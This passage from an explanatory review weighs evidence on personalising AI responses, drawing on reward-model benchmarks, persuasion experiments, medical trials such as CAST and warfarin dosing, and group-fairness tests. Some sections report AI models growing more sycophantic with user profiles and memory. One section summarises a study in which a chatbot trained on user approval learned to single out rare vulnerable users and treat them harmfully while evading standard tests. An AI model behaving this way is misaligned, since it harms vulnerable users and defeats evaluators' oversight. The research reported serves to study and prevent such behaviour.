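In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025), Rezk, Pan and colleagues tested how much this matters. They first checked whether the combined score above still ranked a user's preferred response higher. On the Reddit summaries, the correlation between a reward model's own accuracy and the accuracy of the combined score was only 0.08 to 0.31 by Kendall's tau (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Ignoring ties, this means the more accurate of two reward models gave the more accurate combined score only 54% to 66% of the time.

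They then had the models write. The task was to produce a title for a research abstract, and the score was the overlap in words with the title the researcher had actually chosen. These are the results for the largest language model they used, with 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Accuracy at ranking titles | Word overlap of written titles (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | – | 45.5 |
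| One reward model for everyone | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| Low-rank personal rewards, trained all at once | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Low-rank personal rewards, trained in alternating steps | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| Examples from the user, picked at random | – | 47.4 |
| Examples from the user, picked for similarity | – | 48.9 |

Two reward models that differed by almost 20 points in accuracy led to equally good titles. A third matched the most accurate one at ranking but produced worse titles on average, although its results varied widely between training runs. Putting examples of the user's past preferences in the prompt, without a reward model, worked better than any of the personal reward models.

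That last result is weaker evidence for personalisation than it looks. Examples of real titles show a model what academic titles look like in general, and the titles of a researcher's similar papers probably share topic words with the new one. Isolating the effect of personal style would require a comparison with equally similar examples from other researchers. The benefit also depended on the language model, and the examples made titles from a model with only 0.5 billion parameters slightly worse. Dong and colleagues, who used an older model with 7 billion parameters to rank responses, found that adding a user's past choices gave results close to guessing.

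Rezk and colleagues also show how a common evaluation method can hide such failures. When they used the single reward model to score the titles it had helped to produce, it scored them above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, though the word overlap had risen by only half a point. The reward model had steered the writing towards whatever it scored highly, so high scores were nearly guaranteed.

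In their tests, personal reward models clearly succeeded only on the Reddit summaries, where users' preferences followed a simple binary pattern. One low-rank method ranked 83% of those pairs correctly, compared with 74% for a shared model, and kept nearly all of its accuracy when guiding the language model. On the full set of PRISM test comparisons from new users, the shared model was right 64.5% of the time and the best personal one 62.7%, which is close to what Cai and colleagues found when they reran earlier methods.

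### What artificial users can show

Real users are slow and expensive to study, so many researchers simulate them. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) builds artificial users from ten existing reward models. It collects 10,402 requests, each with eight good responses from different language models, and scores every response with every reward model. Each artificial user is a random set of ten weights that combine these scores as in a low-rank design.

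A single setting controls whether most users nearly copy one of the ten reward models or blend all ten, which makes their tastes similar. With 1,000 such users, a majority preferred the same response for only about half of the requests. When Zollo and colleagues instead prompted a reward model to judge responses as people of various descriptions would, a majority preferred the same response for nearly 90% of requests.

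Simulated users are useful for testing whether a learning method works at all. The researcher knows every user's true preferences, can create as many users as needed, and can measure how quickly the method finds a new user's weights. A method that fails with these perfectly consistent users is unlikely to succeed with real ones.

But the benchmark can't show how much real people would gain. The researcher's choice of setting affects both how much the artificial users disagree and how much tailoring helps. Developers train reward models largely to predict what people in general prefer, so disagreements between the models may come from errors rather than differences in human taste. The artificial users also have the structure that low-rank methods assume, which suits those methods unusually well. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that the users closely resemble people. They compare the benchmark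 to the image collection ImageNet, where telling apart 120 dog breeds isn't a realistic task but progress on it still carried over to real applications.

Another approach is to have a language model play a particular person, as Kirk and colleagues did using GPT-4o and each participant's profile. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real participants did. But when they judged the real participants' conversations, they reversed the order of the personal and pooled models. They identified a participant's favourite model 40% of the time from the real conversations and 32% of the time from the simulated ones, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Such simulations can detect large differences between models but are unreliable for one as small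 as the effect of tailoring. The same doubt applies to the tutoring study, in which a language model played all the students.

Balepur and colleagues found a similar problem with an AI research assistant. It infers a researcher's profile from papers the researcher chooses, proposes ways to adapt a report to that profile, and writes the report. In tests with artificial researchers, language-model judges preferred the personalised proposals to generic ones more than 90% of the time. In a pilot, five real users liked personalised and generic proposals about equally often. All five preferred the personalised reports, but they had helped to shape those reports by choosing among the proposals.

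The main study consisted of 90-minute interviews with 21 computer science researchers. They were satisfied with 73% of what the assistant produced, and their complaints revealed nine common faults that the earlier tests had missed. For example, profiles claimed that something was true of all a person's work when it applied to only one paper, and proposals were so narrow that they would have left out useful material. Balepur and colleagues then gave four language models a definition of each fault and some examples, and asked them to predict which outputs users had disliked. None was significantly more accurate than always predicting "liked", which would have been right two thirds of the time.

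The interviews are more useful for finding faults than for measuring the value of personalisation. The main study had no generic assistant for comparison, so we can't tell from the 73% figure whether personalisation made people more satisfied.

### Tailored persuasion

Researchers have compared tailored and untailored text in large randomised experiments on political persuasion. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages on four issues, tailored to demographic and political details that participants had supplied. In an experiment with 8,587 people, the tailored messages were not significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Margetts said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024) that the research instead highlighted how persuasive GPT's "best message" was without targeting.

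A much larger study found a small effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to language models about political issues. They tried tailoring responses by putting the participant's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt, by training models on conversations labelled with such information, and by using a personalised reward model to select responses. On average, tailoring moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with only telling it to be persuasive. As in the PRISM-X experiment, using a better approach for everyone had several times the effect of tailoring to the individual.

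Later work supports the idea that information matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI lost its advantage over coached elite debaters when it had to write at human speed and length. They didn't test tailoring separately.

Results about opinions may not carry over to other outcomes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence of a correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on actions such as signing a petition. Messages can also be tailored in other ways. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research by Matz and colleagues that matched messages to personality traits, which the large British study did not use. These experiments are also only indirect evidence about satisfaction, because users may not like an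 answer that persuades them.

### Stated needs, remembered history and demographic labels

Systems can get information about a user in different ways, most directly by asking, and the evidence for these methods is uneven. In a follow-up to the *ExPerT* experiment, Park and colleagues showed 16 returning participants three answers to questions they had asked before. Average satisfaction out of 5 was 3.59 for answers that ignored expertise, 4.01 for answers based on the expertise participants had reported, and 3.98 when the system predicted expertise from the question and the person's typing. The results are encouraging for both methods, but the sample was tiny, most participants were in their early twenties, and the study again lacked a group in which everyone was treated as a novice.

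People can also express their preferences by rating answers, as they did for the personally trained model in PRISM-X. Ratings are the only source of information shown, in a blind test with the users themselves, to give a model an advantage over one trained on the same data without that information. The advantage was 1.46 points out of 100.

Remembered conversations have weaker support. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, studied each step a system must take to use them:

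1. The system has to extract facts about the user. Language models often generalised too far, for instance by concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. They also mistook details of a fictional cover letter for the user's own career.
2. It has to decide which facts matter for a new request. Human annotators considered about 20% of the facts relevant, while language models selected 40% to 60%.
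3. It has to use the relevant facts well. Even when the models received only facts that the annotators had approved, the annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than generic ones.

The last figure includes ties, so it doesn't mean that generic answers usually won. Personalised answers from the two best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were slightly better than generic ones on average, while personalisation made answers from two open models worse. The three annotators who judged the answers may not have known what the actual users would like. Zhang and colleagues also found that some of the mistakes are easy to fix. In a small test, a checking model flagged unsupported facts for revision, which raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to over 90%.

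Demographic labels have the least support as a basis for personalisation. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to different personalised versions of a model. Versions given only details such as age, gender and employment had an average rating of 52, while those also given a summary of the person's stated preferences and past conversations averaged 59, about the same as the generic model. Short answers may explain some of the low ratings. But age and employment are poor guides to how much detail someone wants, and a model that relies on them may fall back on stereotypes.

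Participants also found it more acceptable for a system to use what people deliberately tell it, through ratings or stated preferences, than to infer their preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits. On a scale from 0 to 100, average acceptability was 74 for the first approach and 53 for the second. For a developer choosing where to start, asking users directly is the more acceptable and better supported option, but nobody has yet compared stated needs, remembered history and demographic labels in a single blind experiment against a strong general model.

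## Is the response a user prefers the one that serves the user?

Most of the experiments in the previous section judged models by ratings or by which response people chose. These are *surrogate outcomes*, measures that stand in for the outcome that matters because they are quicker or easier to collect. That outcome might be whether the user understood the answer or later made a good decision. Medicine also uses surrogates, and one trial showed that they can fail badly.

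### The CAST trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats, and those who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. The researchers randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment worked for everyone in the trial if suppression is used as a surrogate for survival.

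NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). Heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

"Give the drug to patients whose extra beats it suppresses" is a personalised treatment rule. Its regret was about zero when measured by heartbeats, but it led to nearly five additional deaths per hundred patients.

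The surrogate may mislead more for some people than for others. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes 236 patients who took flecainide for rhythm disorders that start in the upper heart. Their survival over six years didn't differ significantly from that of 154 patients at a research clinic. This is weak evidence, because the comparison was small and not randomised. But *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly extended CAST's result to heart conditions that the trial didn't study.

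### No regret on ratings, large regret on benefit

Let $s(t,a)$ be the average rating that users of type $t$ give response $a$, and $u(t,a)$ the benefit they get from it, on the same scale. The difference, $b(t,a)=s(t,a)-u(t,a)$, is how much the rating overstates the benefit. If $a_s$ is the response that a type rates highest and $a_u$ the one that benefits it most, then

$$u(t,a_u)-u(t,a_s)=\big[s(t,a_u)-s(t,a_s)\big]+\big[b(t,a_s)-b(t,a_u)\big].$$

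The first bracket can't be positive, because $a_s$ has the highest rating. The loss is therefore at most the second bracket, which is how much more the ratings overstate the favourite response than the best one. Loss comes from a type overrating one response relative to another, not from it rating everything generously.

Suppose that users describe a bad plan to a chatbot, which can either point out the problem or agree with them.

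| | Share of users | Rating if critical | Rating if agreeable | Benefit if critical | Benefit if agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who welcome criticism | 80% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Users who want reassurance | 20% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average | | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

A developer who has to give every user the same response and goes by ratings will choose the critical one, which is also best for everyone. If the developer can tailor responses, the highest-rated policy is to agree with users who want reassurance. The average rating rises from 0.66 to 0.72, while the average benefit falls from 0.70 to 0.60. This policy has no regret on ratings but a regret of 0.10 on benefit, all of it from a fifth of users, who lose 0.5 each. More data won't help, because the regret bounds discussed earlier apply to whatever outcome the developer measures.

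Tailoring did harm here because the majority's accurate ratings had been protecting the minority from the agreeable answer. If more than a quarter of users wanted reassurance, that answer would also become the common response. Tailoring would then help slightly, since the users who welcome criticism would at least get it.

### Do people overrate agreement?

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering users when the evidence calls for disagreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested its effects in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some participants received responses that endorsed their behaviour, and others received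 disapproving ones.

Participants rated the endorsing responses 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also said they were more likely to return for similar advice, by 13% in two of the experiments. But they were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

These results fit the users in the table who want reassurance, with some reservations. The comparison didn't include a neutral response, and the main measures were of intentions rather than later behaviour. No outsider had judged the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

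People don't always prefer agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two responses than the less agreeable one. Across three public datasets, the difference was 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and it was often largest where the user was right. When users made unjustified moral claims, however, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on responses, but −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values.

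Records of real use also suggest a conflict between ratings and benefit. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to look for conversations with Claude that might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average.

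### Profiles and memory

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten personal disputes in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the writer had done anything wrong.

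| Model | Sycophantic responses without context | Change with full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

A *memory profile* is a short summary of what the system has learned about a user. For three of the models, a profile increased sycophancy far more than the conversations it summarised did. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile may matter more than the information in it. Llama 4 Scout also became more sycophantic after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so not every increase comes from personalisation.

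Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these effects using 14 models and artificial users. Putting a user's profile directly before a question written for that user raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Another user's profile made little difference, and a long technical conversation slightly reduced agreement. The increase from the user's own profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so developers can evidently build models that use profiles without becoming much more sycophantic.

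The way a system stores memories can also affect how often it adopts a user's mistakes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated users who expressed a misconception in one conversation and later asked a question about it. They measured how often a model that would otherwise have answered correctly repeated the user's mistake instead. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time when it saw the whole earlier conversation, but 18% to 41% of the time with three commercial memory systems. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to about 3%.

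Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how memory systems reduce conversations to short facts, which can keep a user's mistaken belief but omit the assistant's correction. If the user had accepted the correction, one system's rate on moral questions fell from 42% to 7%. Memory helped when the user had been right, correcting 72% to 87% of the models' initial mistakes on moral questions. The models tended to follow stored beliefs whether they were true or false.

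Even a seemingly harmless label like "expert" can cause this problem. *PersistBench* (2026) includes cases in which models defer to a user's clearly mistaken opinion because their memory lists the user as an expert. A system that remembers who is an expert to choose its vocabulary may therefore also correct experts less often.

### Training on users' approval

The studies of profiles and memory tested finished models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead studied what happens when a developer keeps training a model on users' approval. Language models played the users, and the researchers repeatedly retrained a small chatbot on the conversations that received especially good or bad feedback from these simulated users.

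When all the simulated users rewarded harmful behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. In one setting, when only 2% of users rewarded it, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved harmfully towards them, while treating the others appropriately. It learned the tailored policy from the example above without anyone defining user types.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the change, because they didn't resemble conversations with the targeted users. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect on the behaviour, even when they made up to three quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but in some settings the chatbot learned subtler ways to earn approval.

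The researchers programmed some users to reward harmful behaviour, so the simulation can't show how many real people would. But it shows that a model can learn to find such users even when they are uncommon, and that an average over all users can hide what happens to them.

### Ignoring a user's circumstances can also harm

Giving everyone the same answer can also put some users at risk. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) points out that a response can be safe for the general population and unsafe for a particular group. Advice to fast for a day, for example, may be harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone who takes insulin.

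In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models common questions about health and money, without giving any details about the user. A language model then rated the safety of each response twice, once for a generic user and once for a user with a particular profile. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice had written the profiles.

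| Who the response was for | Typical safety rating out of 7 |
|---|---|
| A generic user | 5 |
| A user with low vulnerability | 5–6 |
| A highly vulnerable user | 3 |

The researchers also added up to five facts about the user to the question. For highly vulnerable users, the rating rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating for a generic user. The facts professionals thought most relevant and the facts people said they would disclose had similar effects, since the two lists largely overlapped.

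The size of the gap is uncertain because nobody checked the ratings against experts' judgements. A language model may also give lower ratings whenever it reads that someone is vulnerable, even if the advice is suitable. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) similarly reports that eight models that process images and text gave safer answers when they knew the user's background. Some of its scores directly reward using that background, so part of the improvement comes from the scoring method. More tellingly, none of the models could reliably infer hidden vulnerabilities from the image and conversation alone.

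These findings are compatible with the evidence on sycophancy. A profile can record that a user takes insulin, which affects what answer would benefit them, and that they believe fasting cures diabetes, which mainly affects what answer they would like. The danger comes from using either fact to maximise approval.

### Comparing the remedies

One remedy is to measure delayed outcomes, for example by asking users a month later whether they regret a decision. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a faster version, in which evaluators see a simulation of a response's consequences before they judge the response. It proves that this hindsight generally reduces the mismatch between feedback and benefit to the user. However, the simulation has to predict the consequences correctly.

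Real delayed outcomes are scarce. If only one user in 20 reports back, standard errors are about 4.5 times as large as with ratings from everyone. But a small sample can be enough to find a serious mismatch. In the example, the users who want reassurance gain 0.5 more from the critical answer. Detecting a gap that large takes reports from about 32 of them. If one user in five is of this type and one in 20 reports back, that requires roughly 3,200 users. This assumes that the developer can identify the type, assigns the answers at random, and gets replies from a representative sample.

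Delayed ratings can also be wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that some people who had sent messages written by the chatbot soon regretted it. But most of those who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still held those beliefs, so they would probably still approve of the responses if asked later. CAST avoided this problem by counting deaths, and a tutoring system could use exam results, but many conversations have no comparable measure.

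Another remedy is to ask people for *reflective judgements*, meaning what they want after thinking about it instead of what pleases them at the moment. They can say in advance whether they want the chatbot to challenge them, much as PETRUSHKA asked patients which side effects they most wanted to avoid. The Community Alignment dataset shows no preference for agreement, which is encouraging, but its people, questions and responses were also different, so the way it asked for judgements may not be the reason. Reflection also can't correct for flattery that people don't notice, and Cheng and colleagues report that participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair".

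The third remedy is to *limit which aspects of a response may vary by user*. A developer could let vocabulary, length and examples depend on the user's tastes while keeping factual claims and corrections the same for everyone. In the example, preventing the policy from tailoring its criticism would restore the benefit to 0.70. Unlike the other remedies, this one doesn't require new outcome data, but the developer has to decide in advance which aspects are safe to vary.

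Tone may be one of them. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone had no significant effect on whether participants thought they were right or wanted to make amends. But tone and content can be hard to separate in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

A strict limit would also prevent a chatbot from adapting its advice to someone's illness or debts. A better limit might allow a user's circumstances, but not their opinions, to change the substance of an answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the whole profile when a question calls for correction, which would remove useful information about circumstances along with opinions.

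Some facts about a user are hard to classify. Depression, for instance, may affect both which advice is safe and which answers a person likes. For such facts, the developer could let the policy add warnings or corrections but never remove them, which is how an age-based safeguard might work. Some users would then get warnings they don't need, and would probably give those answers lower ratings.

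## Does tailoring help every group, or only the average?

Developers usually average their results over all users, whether they measure ratings or real benefit. A policy that raises the average can still make some groups worse off, and the smaller a group is, the less its losses affect the average.

### Regret within groups

If the policy class lets every type have its own response, overall regret is the sum of the types' own regrets, weighted by their shares of users:

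$$R(\hat\pi)=\sum_t p_t R_t,\qquad R_t=\max_a u(t,a)-u(t,\hat\pi(t)).$$

A type that makes up 2% of users can have a regret of 0.5 while adding only 0.01 to overall regret. If overall regret is at most $\varepsilon$, type $t$'s regret is only guaranteed to be at most $\varepsilon/p_t$, where $p_t$ is the type's share of users. When regret is measured from 0 to 1, an overall limit of 0.02 therefore still allows a 2% group to have the maximum regret of 1.

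Such a policy may even look successful on average. If it gives 98% of users 0.02 more than the common response would, and the other 2% 0.5 less, the average rises by about 0.01.

An experiment that reports only the average is unlikely to reveal the problem. If half of 2,000 users get the new policy, the difference in average satisfaction has a standard error of about 0.02, twice the small group's effect on that difference. Only about 20 members of the group are under each policy, but a drop of 0.5 among them is more than three times the standard error for the group. A developer who checks the group separately will therefore probably notice a loss that large, but would probably miss a drop of 0.2.

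Overall regret can even be zero while a group loses a lot, as with terse-for-all when the developer permits only uniform rules.

### Gene-guided warfarin dosing

Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, is a real example. Too little leaves patients at risk of clots, too much can cause dangerous bleeding, and the right daily dose ranges from under 1 mg to over 10 mg. Doctors adjust the dose using the INR, a blood test that measures how slowly the blood clots. They usually aim for an INR between 2 and 3, and a common measure of success is the percentage of time a patient spends in that range.

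Some of the variation in dose is genetic. The gene CYP2C9 encodes an enzyme that breaks down warfarin, and VKORC1 encodes the protein that warfarin blocks. *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics* (Asiimwe and Pirmohamed, 2022) reports that in white patients these genes, together with age, height, weight and other drugs, account for about half of the variation. Researchers have written dosing formulas that combine a patient's gene variants with these other factors, and three large trials tested them.

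EU-PACT, in the UK and Sweden, compared gene-guided doses with a fixed three-day series of starting doses. COAG and GIFT, both in the United States, compared gene-guided doses with doses from a formula that used clinical but not genetic information. The shares of white participants below come from *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress*.

| | EU-PACT (2013) | COAG (2013) | GIFT (2017) |
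|---|---|---|---|
| Patients randomised | 455 | 1,015 | 1,650 |
| White participants | 98% | 67% | 91% |
| Comparison group | Fixed starting doses | Clinical formula | Clinical formula |
| Time in range measured over | 12 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Effect of using genes on time in range | +7.1 points | −0.2 points | +3.4 points |

In EU-PACT, patients spent 67.4% of the time in the target range with gene-guided doses and 60.3% without. Those given gene-guided doses reached that range after 21 days on average, compared with 29 for the others, according to *Pharmacogenetics in the Treatment of Cardiovascular Diseases and Its Current Progress*. GIFT studied people aged 65 or over who were having a hip or knee replaced. Of those given gene-guided doses, 10.8% died or had major bleeding, a clot or an INR of 4 or more, compared with 14.7% of the others (p = 0.02).

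COAG found no average benefit, with 45.2% of time in range for gene-guided doses and 45.4% for the clinical formula. But Kimmel, French and colleagues (2013), in *A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing*, report very different results by race:

| | Patients | Gene-guided | Clinical formula | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 255 | 35.2% | 43.5% | −8.3 points (−15.0 to −2.0) |
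| Other patients | 700 | 48.8% | 46.1% | +2.8 points (−1.0 to 6.6) |

The two effects almost exactly cancel when weighted by the number of patients. There are good reasons to believe that the groups really differ. Kimmel and colleagues planned the comparison in advance, examined only a few other characteristics, and found an interaction p-value of 0.003. Earlier research had also found that gene-based formulas worked less well for Black patients. COAG provides weaker evidence that other patients benefit, but GIFT found a gain of 3.7 points among its non-Black patients (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 6.1). A crossover therefore seems likely.

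### What the dosing rules left out

COAG's formula used one VKORC1 variant and two CYP2C9 variants that are common among Europeans but rare in people of African ancestry. About 15% of patients of African ancestry carry at least one of four other CYP2C9 variants (5, 6, 8 and 11), and more than 40% carry the variant rs12777823. These five variants all reduce the dose a patient needs. Padmanabhan, du Toit and Dominiczak (2023), in *Cardiovascular precision medicine*, explain that the formula could misclassify carriers as people who break down warfarin normally, and conclude that it led to substantial overdoses in Black patients.

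COAG's formulas included race as an input, but adjusting for race can only shift the average dose for Black patients, not identify which of them carry a particular variant.

EU-PACT and GIFT also left out the variants specific to African ancestry, but they included few patients whom this omission could harm. Comparing GIFT's overall result with its result for non-Black patients implies an effect near zero for its roughly 100 Black patients. If their outcomes varied as much as in COAG, the standard error of that estimate is about 5 points, which is too large to confirm or rule out the harm seen in COAG.

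These omissions were typical of the field. Asiimwe and Pirmohamed examined 100 formulas developed from groups in which at least 5% of patients were Black. Only 36% of the formulas used any CYP2C9 variant other than the two common in Europeans. Of the 10,046 patients in randomised trials of gene-guided warfarin dosing up to July 2021, only 416 were Black, and two thirds of those were in COAG.

The missing variants are a convincing explanation for the harm, but confirming it would require a trial of a formula that includes them. According to *Warfarin*, a 2018 review, researchers had designed formulas for African-American patients but had not tested them in trials. The Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium, which publishes prescribing guidelines, gives separate advice for patients of African ancestry, based on the four additional CYP2C9 variants. Padmanabhan and colleagues note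 that the American regulator's recommendations cover only the three variants that COAG used.

### Why the trials disagreed

The effects in EU-PACT and COAG differ by 7.3 percentage points. Leaving out COAG's Black patients reduces the gap to 4.3 points, so the mix of patients accounts for about 40% of it.

The comparison groups may explain much of the rest. Kimmel (2015), in *Warfarin pharmacogenomics*, points out that COAG measured what genes add to clinical information, while EU-PACT compared a formula using both genetic and clinical information with a nearly fixed starting dose. Some of EU-PACT's gain may therefore have come from adjusting for age and weight, which doesn't require a genetic test. The depression trials had the same problem of a better default. GIFT supports this explanation. Like COAG, it used a clinical formula for comparison, and its gain for non-Black patients was close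 to COAG's.

Another possible reason the trials differed is the *loading dose*, a larger initial dose that makes the drug work sooner. EU-PACT used one and COAG didn't. Patients with two or more of the tested variants are especially prone to a rapid rise in INR when they start warfarin, so knowing their genes may be more useful when the first doses are large. This could explain why gene-guided dosing helped more in EU-PACT, but not why it harmed Black patients in COAG.

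Late test results seem less important. Only 45% of the patients in COAG's gene-guided group had their results before the first dose, but the delay changed the others' doses by an average of only 0.1 mg a day, with a standard deviation of 0.4 mg. *Pharmacogenomics of CYP2C9* also lists differences in the formulas and genetic tests as possible explanations. Chance may have contributed too, since the remaining 4.3-point gap is only about 1.5 standard errors.

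COAG randomised Black patients between the two formulas, so this uncertainty doesn't undermine the comparison among them. The trials' disagreement matters more for estimating how much other patients gain.

### A test that every group should pass

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose a test for models that ask people which group they belong to. The developer trains one additional model that doesn't use group membership. Let $E_g(h_0)$ be that generic model's error rate for members of group $g$, and $E_g(h_g)$ the personalised model's. Let $E_g(h_{g'})$ be the error rate they would get from the personalised model by claiming to belong to group $g'$. The model passes if, for every group,

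$$E_g(h_g)\le E_g(h_0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad E_g(h_g)\le E_g(h_{g'})\ \text{ for every other group } g'.$$

They call the requirement involving the generic model *rationality*, and the one involving other groups *envy-freeness*. If rationality fails, members of the group would do better to withhold the information, and if envy-freeness fails, they would do better to lie about it. Both requirements apply to a group's average, so a model can meet both and still do worse for some individuals.

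A developer can apply the same test to a response policy by measuring utility instead of error. The policy that gives experts detailed answers and novices terse ones fails both requirements. Experts get a utility of 0.6 from it instead of the 0.8 they would get from the common response, and they could get 0.8 by claiming to be novices.

It may seem surprising that a model with more information can do worse for a group. Suriyakumar and colleagues show how with an example, told here as a model that predicts who has a disease:

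| Group | People | Who has the disease | Errors of the generic model | Errors of the personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | Nobody | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | Everybody | 25 | 0 |
| Old women | 25 | Everybody | 25 | 0 |
| Old men | 27 | Nobody | 0 | 0 |

The personalised model adds one amount to a person's risk score for being young and another for being female. To predict the disease for the young men and the old women, the model must make each amount large enough to trigger a positive prediction on its own. Young women get both amounts, so the model wrongly predicts the disease for all of them. Training favours this model because it reduces total errors from 50 to 24. Giving each combination of age and sex its own adjustment would solve the problem, but the model would have less data for each one.

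Developers can also cause such failures by choosing between candidate models according to average accuracy, since this favours whichever model suits the largest groups.

### How often clinical models fail

Suriyakumar and colleagues ran the test on six medical datasets, with groups defined mostly by age and sex. They started with a standard design, a logistic regression with a separate adjustment for each characteristic. At least one group had a statistically significant failure on four of the six datasets when they measured error rates, and on five when they measured how well the model ranked patients by risk or how accurate its predicted probabilities were.

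The tests used a lenient 10% significance level. At that level, six independent tests have a 47% chance of at least one false alarm if there is no correction for multiple testing. The failures therefore show that the problem is common in these datasets, but not exactly how common it is elsewhere.

Among 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury, adding sex and race to a model that predicted death reduced its overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points, but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men whose race was recorded as "other". The error rate for men in the "other" category would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported any other race.

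The simplest remedy is to use the generic model for any group that tailoring harms. In COAG, this would mean using the clinical formula for Black patients and the gene-guided one for everyone else. By the trial's estimates, patients would then spend about 47.4% of the time in range, compared with 45.4% if everyone's dose came from the clinical formula. The 47.4% is probably a little too high, because the rule was chosen using the same data. A formula that included the missing variants might do better for Black patients than one that uses no genetic data.

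Training a separate model for each group removed every failure on one dataset, but on another it increased errors by 10% for HIV-positive patients over 30. No method worked everywhere, so Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that developers need to check each model.

Such checks need enough people from each group. The researchers derive a bound on how many members a group needs before a gain in the training data guarantees a gain for new members. For a gain of 5 percentage points, a VC dimension of 5 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 86,000 members. Comparing two finished models on held-out people takes far fewer. If the models disagree on 10% of cases, about 300 members of the group give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. If the group makes up 2% of users, a developer who recruits at random still needs about 15,000 people to reach those 300.

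### Users with uncommon preferences

Personalised reward models have a similar problem with people with unusual tastes, though they are meant to learn each person's preferences. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured this on two sets of simulated users. The first set came from PersonalLLM, the benchmark that builds users from ten existing reward models. Its minority was the 15% of users whose choices were least shared by the others. In the second set, 60% of users preferred an academic style, 25% preferred a business style, and 5% preferred each of three minority styles.

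The table gives the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly:

| Reward model | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | Styles, minority | Styles, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Group preference optimisation | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
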